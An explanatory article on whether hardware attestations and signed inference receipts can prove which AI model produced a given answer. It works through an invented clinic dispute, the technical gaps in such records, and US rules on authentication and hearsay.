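# Hardware records of AI model use as evidence in court, in regulation and under treaties

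## What these records are and what a court asks of a record

Most people who rely on an AI model never see the computer that runs it. A clinic or a bank sends a request to a company's servers, which run a model and return an answer. The answer seldom carries a reliable mark of the model that produced it, and two different models can return the same sentence. When an answer leads to an injury, a broken contract or an alleged breach of a rule, people outside the company need some other way to establish which model ran.

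Many recent server processors and some AI chips can issue an attestation, a statement about the software and data on the machine that is signed with a secret key stored in the chip. With the right design, the attestation can cover the AI model and even a single answer.

Cloud customers wanted such statements first, because they needed assurance that the owner of a rented machine could not read or alter their work. AI policy researchers took up the idea later. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that regulation of large-scale computing needs "reliable, externally verifiable claims" about its use. Without them, each developer may suspect its rivals of breaking the rules and race ahead.

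"Attestation" also has a looser sense. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the word to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, including the paperwork in which a company documents a model's approved use. In such paperwork a person gives the assurance, whereas a hardware attestation is a machine record, meaning data that a device produces by its own operation, with no person stating its content.

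### An invented dispute, and the log that would normally settle it

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI service to sort the messages patients send overnight. Its contract with the supplier requires model A, which the clinic tested before signing. One night the service marks a patient's message as routine, nobody reads it until the next afternoon, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The patient sues, claiming the supplier had by then switched to model B, which costs less to run and misses more emergencies. The supplier denies this and offers a signed record for that night that reads "model A". The supplier is a party to the dispute and also operates the server hardware.

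Without the signed record, the supplier would probably offer its log, a file in which its software records the time, account and model name for each request. Litigants already fight over such files. On December 1, 2026, a federal judge in New York gave Udio, which runs an AI music generator, until December 18 to give Sony Music a sample of its records of what users typed and what the generator produced, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The two companies had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in another copyright case, the New York Times and other news organizations asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging in their motion that it deleted ChatGPT conversation logs. In both cases the defendant made and held the logs, though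 neither dispute is about which model ran.

A line reading "model A" in the clinic supplier's log could be true, or it could come from a settings file that nobody updated after the switch, or from an employee who edited the log after the complaint arrived. Signing the log helps only with the later edit. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that the signature shows that the record was signed with a key the operator's software holds, but not what that software was. He compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. A flight data recorder is trusted more because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

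### How a chip makes an attestation, and who checks it

Attestation is usually used with a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside or interfere. The owner can falsely claim to be using one, so the assurance has to come from the chip. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a speaker describes asking a colleague he does not trust to run his program in a protected environment. The colleague replies that he has done it, but the speaker cannot rely on the reply because he does not trust the colleague.

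*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the three main parties to such an exchange. The attester is the machine that makes claims about itself, the verifier checks those claims, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by deciding to send the machine confidential data. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes most internet specifications, released the document in 2023 as RFC 9334. It is informational rather than a formal internet standard, but later work, including Sokolov's, has adopted its vocabulary. Its term "Evidence" can mislead lawyers, because it means only the set of claims that the attester sends to the verifier.

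The process starts with measurement. As each piece of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short number that works as a fingerprint: change one character of the input and the hash comes out entirely different. In a common design the chip folds each new hash into a protected register. If R is the register's present value, c the component now loading and H the hash function, the new value is

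R′ = H(R ‖ H(c))

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot write a value of its choice into it, so the final number depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list the usual contents: firmware, the bootloader that starts the operating system, the operating system itself and the application code. The file that holds the AI model gets a fingerprint of its own only if the engineers arrange for one.

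Next the chip signs the measurements. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the factory fuses a unique secret into the chip and that secret is used to certify the signing keys. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but a valid signature doesn't show that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate for the key, and the verifier follows the chain of certificates up to the maker's root key.

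The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that the approved software and model should have. The signed statement contains a hash, a string of digits from which the model's name cannot be recovered. Someone must supply a list that pairs the digits with the name "model A". In the clinic's case that might be the model's developer or the supplier itself, and a court would want to know which.

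The last check guards against reuse. A supplier that ran model A in March could keep a genuine statement from March and present it in June. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh, unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in what it signs, so the statement must date from after the verifier chose the number. Birkholz and colleagues also allow signed timestamps, but they warn that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from outside. If a patient's lawyer challenges the server a year after a disputed message, the reply will describe the server as it is that day, so the useful record is one that somebody requested and kept on the night of the message.

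Even a fresh statement describes a machine, while the patient's complaint concerns one answer. Output binding closes that gap by putting the fingerprint of the answer into the signed statement. Sokolov tried it out on a security chip simulated in software:

- With the expected measurements and a fresh nonce, the statement passed.
- When he changed the measurement that stood for the model, the check reported a mismatch with the reference value.
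- When he replayed an old statement against a new nonce, the check failed it as stale.
- When he attached a forged outcome to a valid statement, the signature check failed.

The test shows that the steps fit together. It does not show how well a real chip resists attack, and it used a stand-in fingerprint rather than an actual model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's isolated cloud environments, using a small Llama model. In their protocol, one signed statement links the model's fingerprint, the user's prompt, the response and the model's score on an earlier safety audit. The prototype ran about a hundred times slower than the same model on a graphics chip, mostly because it had to use ordinary processors. They expect an overhead as low as fivefold with suitable AI chips. They also foresee use "in court after an accident", where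 the operator of a self-driving car would prove that the model driving it was the audited one.

If every check succeeds, the relying party has good grounds to believe that a genuine protected environment started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of those grounds depends on the hardware design, the chip maker's own security and whether the reference list was up to date. Whether anyone can forge the statement and how much of a party's story it supports are separate questions.

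It also matters who plays each role. In the clinic's case, the supplier's server is the attester. The relying party was the clinic on the night, and is the judge or jury at trial. RFC 9334 allows one organization to hold several roles, so the supplier could act as verifier of its own machine, and an outsider would again have to take the supplier's word. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for one of the AI company's hosted services: on AMD processors, a Cohere program running on the customer's side checks the statement, and on Intel processors, a service run by Intel does.

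### How common these records are

A clinic that bought its AI from one of the largest vendors would probably have no such record today. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none exposes attested model use through its ordinary interface or issues a hardware certificate with each output. It estimates that attested model use through ordinary interfaces is two to three years away, delayed more by product decisions than by missing technology, and that certificates for each output need five to ten years of research. Its remark that Anthropic documents no confidential inference needs a qualification, since Anthropic has published a paper on the subject with the security firm Pattern Labs, although publishing that paper does not give customers a certificate.

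Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, so that their systems can recognize it when a customer sends it back. The vendor holds the signing key, so an outsider who relies on the signature is still trusting the vendor. Attested services do exist. Besides Cohere's, Gloria Z describes designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil that are already in production, mostly to prove to users that the company cannot read their data.

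Searches of the web, the news and recent research papers up to early December 2026 found no court ruling on an attestation of an AI workload. The searches did not cover case-law databases, so an obscure decision may exist. For now the best guide is how courts treat records in general and older machine records in particular.

### What a court asks of any record

The party that offers an item must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Federal courts in the United States apply Rule 901(a), which requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that this is so, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011). Crushendo's *FRE 901 Authentication, Identification*, a study aid, gives the same wording as current in November 2026. This standard is low. The Evidence Code, a Florida trial lawyer's guide to that state's matching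 rule, explains that the judge checks for a basic showing and leaves the jury to decide whether the evidence is believable. The clinic's supplier would have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the file is the statement its server issued on the night in question, but it would not have to persuade the judge that model A ran.

Authentication is one requirement for admissibility, which is whether the court may consider an item at all. The item must also be relevant, and no other rule may exclude it. Whoever decides the facts, whether a jury, a judge sitting alone, a regulator or a treaty body, then decides the item's weight, meaning how persuasive it is. An attestation could easily be admitted but carry little weight, for example because the supplier wrote the reference list itself. Many courts outside the United States admit documents more freely and resolve most doubts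 about them when deciding weight.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its content is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker. The federal rules define a "statement" as something a person asserts, so many American courts hold that data a machine generates by itself is not hearsay. On that reasoning, the chip's measurements are not hearsay, but the label "model A" may be, because a person decided which fingerprint belongs to that name and entered it in the reference list. The supplier may need an exception for that entry, such as the one for records that a business keeps in the ordinary course of its work.

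Finally, the law sets how sure the decision-maker must be. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" in the US and the "balance of probabilities" in England). Some American civil claims, often including fraud, require clear and convincing evidence, a standard between those two. Formal hearings before US federal agencies normally use the preponderance standard, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). If the company appeals, the reviewing court applies the more lenient test of whether substantial evidence supports the agency's finding.

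These thresholds apply to the facts a party has to prove, and no single exhibit has to meet them. In the clinic's case, a patient whose claim depends on the switch must show that model B probably ran, while the supplier need not prove that model A did. If the record leaves the jury thinking the two equally likely, the claim fails. If a prosecutor charges the supplier with faking the record, the prosecution must prove the forgery beyond reasonable doubt, and a jury that thinks the record is only probably false must acquit.

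## Reading the record: which claims an attestation proves

The supplier in the clinic's case wants the court to accept that model A produced this output for this patient at this time. That statement combines at least eight claims. Three are about the machine: the chip was genuine, its protected mode was on, and it had loaded known software. A fourth is that this software was running model A's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Four more are that the patient's message went in, that the answer "routine" came out, that this happened at a particular time, and that it was done for a particular customer. The patient's lawyer can dispute any one of these claims while accepting the rest, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

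Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, sorts such claims by how far an outsider can check them. This Internet-Draft, a work in progress that expires in January 2027, defines a signed receipt for a single AI request. Software inside a trusted execution environment signs the receipt's sixteen required fields. The signature proves only that the software wrote those values. Some fields have no other support, including the model's name and version, which are text the operator chooses. An outsider can confirm other fields if they hold the matching item. The clinic can recompute the fingerprint of its own request, and anyone with a trusted fingerprint of model A can compare it with the one in the receipt. The software measurements count as hardware evidence only after a verifier has obtained the chip's own attestation and found the same values in it.

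A signed entry containing only the name "model A" adds little to the supplier's ordinary log. A court's expert would look for the model's fingerprint, and then for a reason to trust that fingerprint.

### The chip, its protected mode and its software

The strongest evidence concerns the hardware itself. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the arithmetic when a model answers, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia's GPUs attest. The GPU derives its signing key from fingerprints of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) combined with the secret fused into it at the factory. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia's root key. The signed report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier then downloads Nvidia's reference values for that driver and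 firmware version. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds that the verifier also checks with Nvidia for revoked certificates.

GPU attestations describe the GPU but don't identify the AI model running on it. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from its verification service, which passes GPU evidence to Nvidia for checking. For each GPU, the sample lists the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, the nonce and the state of the certificates. It also reports that debugging was off, secure boot was on and the measurements matched. It has no field for an AI model, and the GPU would produce the same result with a different model in its memory.

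Intel warns that GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution, because the protected environment on the main processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that goes to it. Tsyrulnikov's receipts have the opposite gap. They cover only the main processor, and the draft forbids presenting one as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode.

The protected environment on the processor is usually a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the hardware isolates from its host. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what each type of processor measures. With Intel's technology, one register holds the fingerprint of the firmware that launches the virtual machine. Four more cover the firmware's settings, the operating system and, in the last register, items specific to the workload. With AMD's technology on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the chip measures a layer of Azure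 firmware, and a software version of a security chip inside that layer measures the operating system. The AMD signature therefore covers the operating system only indirectly, through the firmware.

In both technologies, the signed statement also has space for data supplied by the software inside the protected environment, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains for AMD. Intel's space is 64 bytes long, enough for one or two fingerprints. Most of what a court would want to know about a model, a message or an answer enters the signed statement through this space or through a register that the software can extend.

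A matching fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. For example, in May 2026 *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested AI services every day, found that Phala's models on the RedPill service started from a development version of the operating system, with a script that installed a login key for the operator. The script was part of the measured software, so the fingerprint would still have matched, and an expert would have had to read the script to see that the operator could log in.

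Schambach and colleagues describe a similar weakness. An administrator of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers, can open a command session inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. Cohere addresses this with a measured policy that lets only approved programs run.

Verifiers can also reach different results on identical evidence. When an Intel machine's security updates are out of date, Cohere's service shows a warning and may still accept the machine. Under Tsyrulnikov's draft, the verifier is to reject such a machine if the receipt is meant to prove anything about production use. A court told that an attestation passed would therefore need to know which verifier's rules were applied.

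### The weights

The launch measurements usually don't cover a model's weights, because the server loads them after it starts. Software that the chip has already measured can hash the weights instead. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named prototype on Amazon's cloud, describes an open-source server that hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed statement. A verifier can believe the hash after reading the server's source code and confirming from the chip's measurements that this code was running. The signature would still be valid if the program hashed one file and loaded another, so the patient's expert should ask for the source code.

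Engineers can also put the model inside the measured image the machine boots from. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, any change to the model changes the measurements of its encrypted service. Cohere's field-by-field list includes the inference software and its configuration but has no separate entry for the weights, so a lawyer who relies on such a record should ask Cohere's engineers which measurement covers the model file.

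A less direct method uses encryption. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model arrives encrypted, and a key server releases the key only after the evidence for the processor, the GPU and the software passes verification. If model A has its own key, the key server's log can show that an approved machine was able to open model A, but not that the machine used it for the patient's message.

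Each method yields a hash or a key, and someone still has to connect it to the name "model A". If a model's weights are public, any expert can download the file and compute the hash. For a private model, only the developer can supply the reference value. *Attestable Audit* proposes a certificate that ties a private model's hash to a property such as a benchmark score without revealing the weights. This would help a regulator who cares about the score more than it would help the clinic, whose contract names a model.

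### The message and the answer

Output binding connects the answer to the attested machine, but a receipt also has to include the message's fingerprint. If the clinic's model returns only "routine" or "urgent", the fingerprint of "routine" is identical for every patient who received that label, so it doesn't identify the message that led to it. Short answers also weaken privacy. Tsyrulnikov notes that anyone who sees the receipt can hash each possible answer and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but then only people who hold that value can check the receipt.

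A receipt with both fingerprints records that a message and a response were paired, but Tsyrulnikov states that the fingerprints do not prove that the response is the model's output for that message. That conclusion depends on the measured software having passed the message to the model and returned the model's output. Other companies' servers may also sit between the clinic and the model. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link the request as the customer sent it to the response as the customer received it. These records distinguish changes the customer accepted, such as an intermediary reformatting the answer, from unauthorized changes.

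In the experiment with a simulated security chip, Sokolov bound the outcome to the signed statement by hashing it with the fresh nonce and placing the hash in the part of the statement reserved for outside data. He labels the good state "Attested", the swapped model fingerprint "Contested" and the replayed statement "Expired", names that a non-specialist could use. The forged outcome did not reach the labelling stage.

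A separate scale covers whether someone with authority approved the action. An action can therefore be both authorized and contested if the log shows nothing wrong but the machine's measurements do not match the reference list. In court, a "Contested" result would need an explanation before it counted against the supplier, because a supplier that updated its software but forgot to update the reference list would get the same label as one that had switched models.

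Besides the simulated chip and the stand-in for the model, Sokolov names four limits on his test:

- The verifier was a minimal stand-in that did not check the chip maker's endorsements.
- The record of the agent's action was synthetic.
- His labels only provisionally match the vocabulary that the Internet Engineering Task Force is still drafting.
- He tried only one kind of failure for each label, producing "Expired" with a replay and never with a lapsed certificate.

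He adds that models often choose words partly at random. The binding still holds, but a third party who runs the model again may get a different answer.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, went further by using real hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and real models. For a single answer, their signed statement covers

h(q), h(M), h(T), h(r), G

where h is the hash function, q the query, M the model, r the response and G the GPU's own attestation. T is the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads. In a longer conversation the statement also covers the hash of everything said so far, because earlier messages influence the next answer.

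The cost depends on how often the system hashes the model. With one prompt, the runs took between 1.8 and 3 times as long as without the measurements. The worst case, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, went from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and hashing accounted for about 27 of them. In a session of 50 prompts the hashing took almost the same 28 seconds, so the whole session ran only 13 percent longer. For the other two models the increase was 4 and 7 percent. (Chantasantitam and colleagues report the cost as a share of total running time, which gives 4 to 11 percent for sessions and 46 to 66 percent for single prompts.)

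*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids repeating the computation by hashing the model once at startup and reusing the result for every answer. The verifier then has to trust that the measured software has kept the weights unchanged since startup, which might have been weeks earlier on the clinic's server.

### Changes that leave the name "model A" in place

The supplier could have changed how messages were sorted while still using model A. The easiest way is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each user's message. A new instruction to mark fewer messages as urgent would leave the weights and their hash unchanged. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes a fixed system prompt in each signed proof. PAL\*M has no separate entry for the system prompt, and Tsyrulnikov's receipt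 hashes the request as one string, whose contents depend on the operator's software. If that string omits the system prompt, the receipt cannot be used to detect a change to it. If the string includes the prompt, the clinic cannot recompute the hash from its own copy of the message unless the supplier discloses the prompt.

Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, raise the same problem. Tsyrulnikov leaves them to a future version of the format and warns that even then they would be only unverified values supplied by the software.

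An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without altering the main file. One of the hashing schemes in Tsyrulnikov's draft covers a single weights file, so an adapter stored in a second file would not change the hash. Another covers a list of all the files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the base model and its adapter together. The clinic's expert would need to know which method the supplier used before drawing any conclusion from a matching hash.

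Operators also compress models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time, and the compressed model's answers can differ. If the supplier compressed model A before the file was hashed, the hash will not match. The supplier may argue that the contract's "model A" includes compressed versions, and the judge would have to settle that from the contract. PAL\*M can link the new file to the old one by attesting the compression, which added about 5 percent to the running time. If the server compressed the weights after hashing them, the hash would match model A although the computation differed. Tsyrulnikov warns that the hash identifies the stored files and not the exact calculation.

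Finally, the request may have gone to another model. Many services receive requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them to a model, and a busy service may send some to a fallback model. An attestation of the gateway identifies the gateway's software but not the server behind it. In the registry's results, all four NEAR AI models that answered passed the checks on the gateway and failed the check on the server behind it. On May 5, 2026, a client program that compared the name of the serving model with the name requested detected that the service had substituted a Qwen model for DeepSeek-V3.1 without notice. If the clinic's supplier had used fallback routing, model B could have handled the message even if the gateway's record was genuine.

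### The time, the patient and the missing records

Signed receipts contain a time, but Tsyrulnikov notes that Amazon's isolated environments, for example, take it from the host machine. A nonce is better evidence, but it demonstrates freshness only to the party that chose it, so the patient's expert could learn nothing from a number picked by the supplier's own software. The hardware attestation behind a receipt typically dates from the server's startup. It shows that the signing key belonged to attested software, but the time of an individual answer depends on trusting that software to report it correctly.

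The hardware cannot identify the patient. Tsyrulnikov's format has no field for the customer, and verifiers must reject a receipt that contains additional fields. The clinic's own files have to link the receipt to the patient. They should contain the patient's message exactly as the clinic sent it, so that its hash matches the one in the receipt.

A receipt also cannot prove that no other model ran. Suppose the supplier ran the patient's message through both model A and model B, and returned B's answer to the clinic. If both models answered "routine", the supplier could offer a genuine receipt for model A, and every fingerprint in it would match the clinic's records. Numbering the receipts would not expose this, because the numbers restart whenever the software does and do not cover work done elsewhere.

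The clinic is better protected if the proof arrives with the answer. Cohere's client program encrypts each request so that only an attested machine can read it, and Cohere states that every response includes an attestation certificate, which the customer can keep. Cohere's documentation says the certificate covers the policy, the processor, the GPU and the software, but does not mention a fingerprint of the answer. The clinic would therefore have to show from its own records which answer came with which certificate. Cohere also warns customers not to treat the attestation details shown in its app as proof about a particular request.

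### Which services offered attested answers in 2026

The services that offered such records in 2026 mostly ran models with public weights. Cohere's encrypted service, still in beta, runs open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* promises an attestation report, a signed receipt and a response hash for each response. Chutes' *Private inference* listed 18 models and treats fetching the evidence and verifying it as separate steps. Chutes' guidance forbids web pages from stating that attestation has passed if nobody has run the verification. NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Venice also offered attested models.

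Only one of the 22 entries in the registry's table passed every automated check required for its type. Several of the others failed because a server did not answer or no longer recognized the model's name. The count therefore shows that an outsider would have found many of the services hard to verify, but it does not show how many were insecure.

Ansari found that the four largest vendors did not offer attested answers through their ordinary interfaces. Google attests machines internally for Private AI Compute, its system for handling personal data in the cloud. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes a Google brief under which each machine must match Google's "internal reference values". *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Private AI Compute's guarantees as difficult to verify from outside. In a lawsuit against Google, the company would therefore hold both the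 evidence and the reference values needed to interpret it.

Lost speed no longer explains the absence well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off and found that well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their output, while standard configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35 to 63 percent on an older GPU, with the smallest loss when the server handled many requests at once. Neither study measured the overhead of producing a signed record for every answer, which PAL\*M suggests is small once the server has hashed the model.

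### The clinic's record, claim by claim

The table assumes that the supplier offers a processor attestation, a GPU attestation and a signed receipt for the patient's message.

| Claim | Proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The chip was genuine | Signatures that lead back to the chip maker's root key | The court has to trust the maker and the security of its keys |
| Protected mode was on | Debug, secure boot and mode settings in both attestations | A receipt that covers only the processor leaves the GPU unproven |
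| Known software had loaded | Launch measurements that match reference values | A match does not show that the software was harmless or that nobody logged in later |
| Model A's weights were in use | A hash of the weights, computed by measured software, that matches the developer's value | The hash may miss an adapter or later compression, and the name "model A" alone proves nothing |
| This message went in | A request hash that the clinic recomputes from its saved copy | The hash may leave out the system prompt, or an intermediary may have changed the message |
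| This answer came out | A response hash in the same signed receipt | The measured software must have paired them honestly, and another model may have produced the answer that the clinic received |
| It happened that night | A nonce that the clinic chose and kept with the reply | Without one, the time comes from a clock that the supplier may control |
| It was for this patient | The clinic's own files, matched to the request hash | No chip can prove this |

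## Getting the record admitted in a United States court

Suppose the patient sues in federal court. The supplier wants the jury to see proof that model A sorted the message, and it has four things to offer:

- the signed files from that night, meaning the two attestations and the receipt for the message
- the reference list that pairs a fingerprint with the name "model A"
- a verifier's report that the fingerprints match
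- a witness who can explain the rest

Each piece of evidence can be excluded for a different reason. If a judge admitted the signed files but excluded the reference list, the jury would see a string of digits with no model name attached. Many state courts follow rules similar to the federal ones, though details differ.

### Authentication by a witness or by certificate

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets the low standard for authentication. One, in Rule 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. The supplier's engineer could testify that the server writes a receipt for every message and that she copied the one offered in court from its files.

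Rule 901(b)(9) fits machine output more closely. It calls for evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The description would explain how the chip measures and signs. Showing accuracy requires further evidence, such as a test in which the engineer loads model A and then model B on the same kind of server and shows that the fingerprint in the receipt changes.

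Since December 2017, a party has been able to authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of a witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and in practice the person signing the certificate compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the original. Matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the original, but the original could still be false.

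Both rules require "a qualified person" to sign, but that person need not be independent. The supplier's engineer knows how the server loaded the model, but the patient's lawyer will point out to the jury that she works for the supplier. An employee of the chip maker could vouch for the signing key but would know little about the supplier's software. An outside expert could check every signature and hash but could not say how the supplier had stored the files since that night. The supplier may therefore need certificates from two or three people. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, quotes a treatise by Victor Gold. Gold writes that if a claim of accuracy requires specialized knowledge, the certificate should establish that the signer is an expert.

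The certificate has to contain whatever a live witness would need to say on the stand. For the clinic record, that means at least:

- the hash of the exact file on offer, and where the supplier has kept the file
- how the chip and the software made the record, with the versions in use
- which files the model's fingerprint covers, and whether it leaves out adapters or later compression
- the tests that show the process gives accurate results
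- the signer's job and training, and how the signer knows all this

The signer certifies under penalty of perjury. Before trial, the supplier must give the patient's side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. According to the official note to Rule 902(13), a challenger may need technical information and perhaps a forensic expert, so a certificate that arrives a week before trial might be too late.

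A certificate settles only authenticity. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, wrote in a draft note that Rule 902(13) "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability". The patient can still object that the record is hearsay or that the method behind it is unsound.

### How judges have applied the accuracy requirement

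The Texas Law Review essay examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 that discuss authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). Twelve were civil cases and seven were criminal. In 12 of the 19, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible, and in the other seven the evidence failed. Nearly all the disputes involved fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS units.

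Only two of the parties offering evidence relied on the rule, and both succeeded. In the other 17 cases, the judge or the opposing party brought it up, and the evidence still got past the authentication dispute in 10 of them, usually with help from another method. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mention testimony from a witness with knowledge.

These figures do not show how likely a court is to admit an attestation. The essay could count only written opinions in legal databases, and judges mostly write about evidence that somebody contests, so certificates that nobody challenged are largely missing from the count. The judges' reasons for refusing evidence are more useful to the clinic's supplier than the totals.

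In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a party offered data on the movements of a UPS truck, with certificates attached. The federal court in southern Mississippi held that the data was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the process or system. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in Brooklyn asked for a blanket ruling admitting spreadsheets of encrypted messages, which AI had allegedly decrypted and organized. The judge refused, writing that the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information.

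A supplier that certified only that "the attached is a true record from our systems" would probably fail to get the record admitted under either ruling, because it would have identified the file's source without giving a reason to believe its contents.

Some judges require less. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a witness had tracked missing mail with an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, and did not know how it worked. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted her testimony as enough. The supplier could cite the case, but few jurors have heard of a measurement register, while most have some idea what a tracking tag does.

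Evidence scholars disagree about whether accuracy belongs in authentication. Professor Edward Imwinkelried argues that every other example in Rule 901(b) concerns a particular item, while 901(b)(9) concerns the system that makes items. He wants 901(b)(9) repealed, so that courts would test the system's validity under the stricter rules for experts. The committee's reporter, Professor Daniel Capra, agrees that the accuracy language is in the wrong place and has noted that the *Gogic* ruling is open to that criticism. But he advised against repeal because courts may need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) accepted his advice. A supplier cannot know which view its judge will take, so the safe course is to put the accuracy evidence in the certificate.

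### Hearsay: what the chip computed and what a person typed

The usual authority for the rule that a machine's own output is not hearsay is *United States v. Washington* (2007). Police stopped a driver, and a laboratory tested his blood with instruments that detected alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director interpreted the printouts for the jury, but the three technicians who had operated the instruments did not testify. The driver argued that the results were the technicians' statements and that he had a right to question the technicians. The appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that the technicians could not have known from their own observation what was in the blood, so the data came from the instruments, and only a person can make a statement under the hearsay rule. The court treated whether the instruments worked properly as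 a question of authentication.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant was charged with illegally re-entering the United States and claimed that border agents had arrested him while he was still in Mexico. An agent had recorded the GPS coordinates of the arrest, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the image was not hearsay, and that the tack was not hearsay either because the program had placed it automatically once somebody entered the coordinates. The court added that if a person had placed and labeled the tack by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay".

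In the clinic's record, the chip's hashes are like the automatic tack, and the typed name "model A" is like one placed by hand.

| Item | Where its content comes from | Likely result if the supplier offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurements and signature | The chip's own computation | Not hearsay under *Washington* |
| Hashes of the weights, message and answer | Software that runs without human input | Probably not hearsay |
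| Model name in the receipt | An employee's entry in the settings | Hearsay unless an exception applies |
| Reference list | The developer's or supplier's staff | Hearsay unless an exception applies |
| Chip maker's certificate for the key | The maker's automated system, applying the maker's decisions | Open to argument |
| Developer's letter, written for the lawsuit, pairing the hash with model A | The person who signed it | Hearsay, and the writer may have to testify |

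The most promising exception is Rule 803(6), for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, and the company must keep such records as a regular practice. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. A reference list that the developer updates with every release could qualify, but one that the supplier drew up after the patient complained probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railroad's own report on a crossing accident because its main use was in litigation, not in running the railroad. If the developer publishes its fingerprints and engineers generally rely on them, the supplier can also argue for admission under Rule 803(17), which covers published lists and directories.

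The patient can get the same documents admitted more easily. A party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it, so the patient could use the supplier's settings file against the supplier without needing a hearsay exception. If the file reads "model B", the supplier would have to explain it.

A nurse at the clinic might instead have asked the service which model it was and received the reply "I am model B". Models can get their own names wrong. Yet American evidence rules contain no clear barrier to the nurse's testimony, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. This change would cover the chatbot's reply but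 should not affect the chip's measurement, since computing a hash involves no AI, although a loosely worded amendment could blur the difference.

### Criminal trials and the right to confront witnesses

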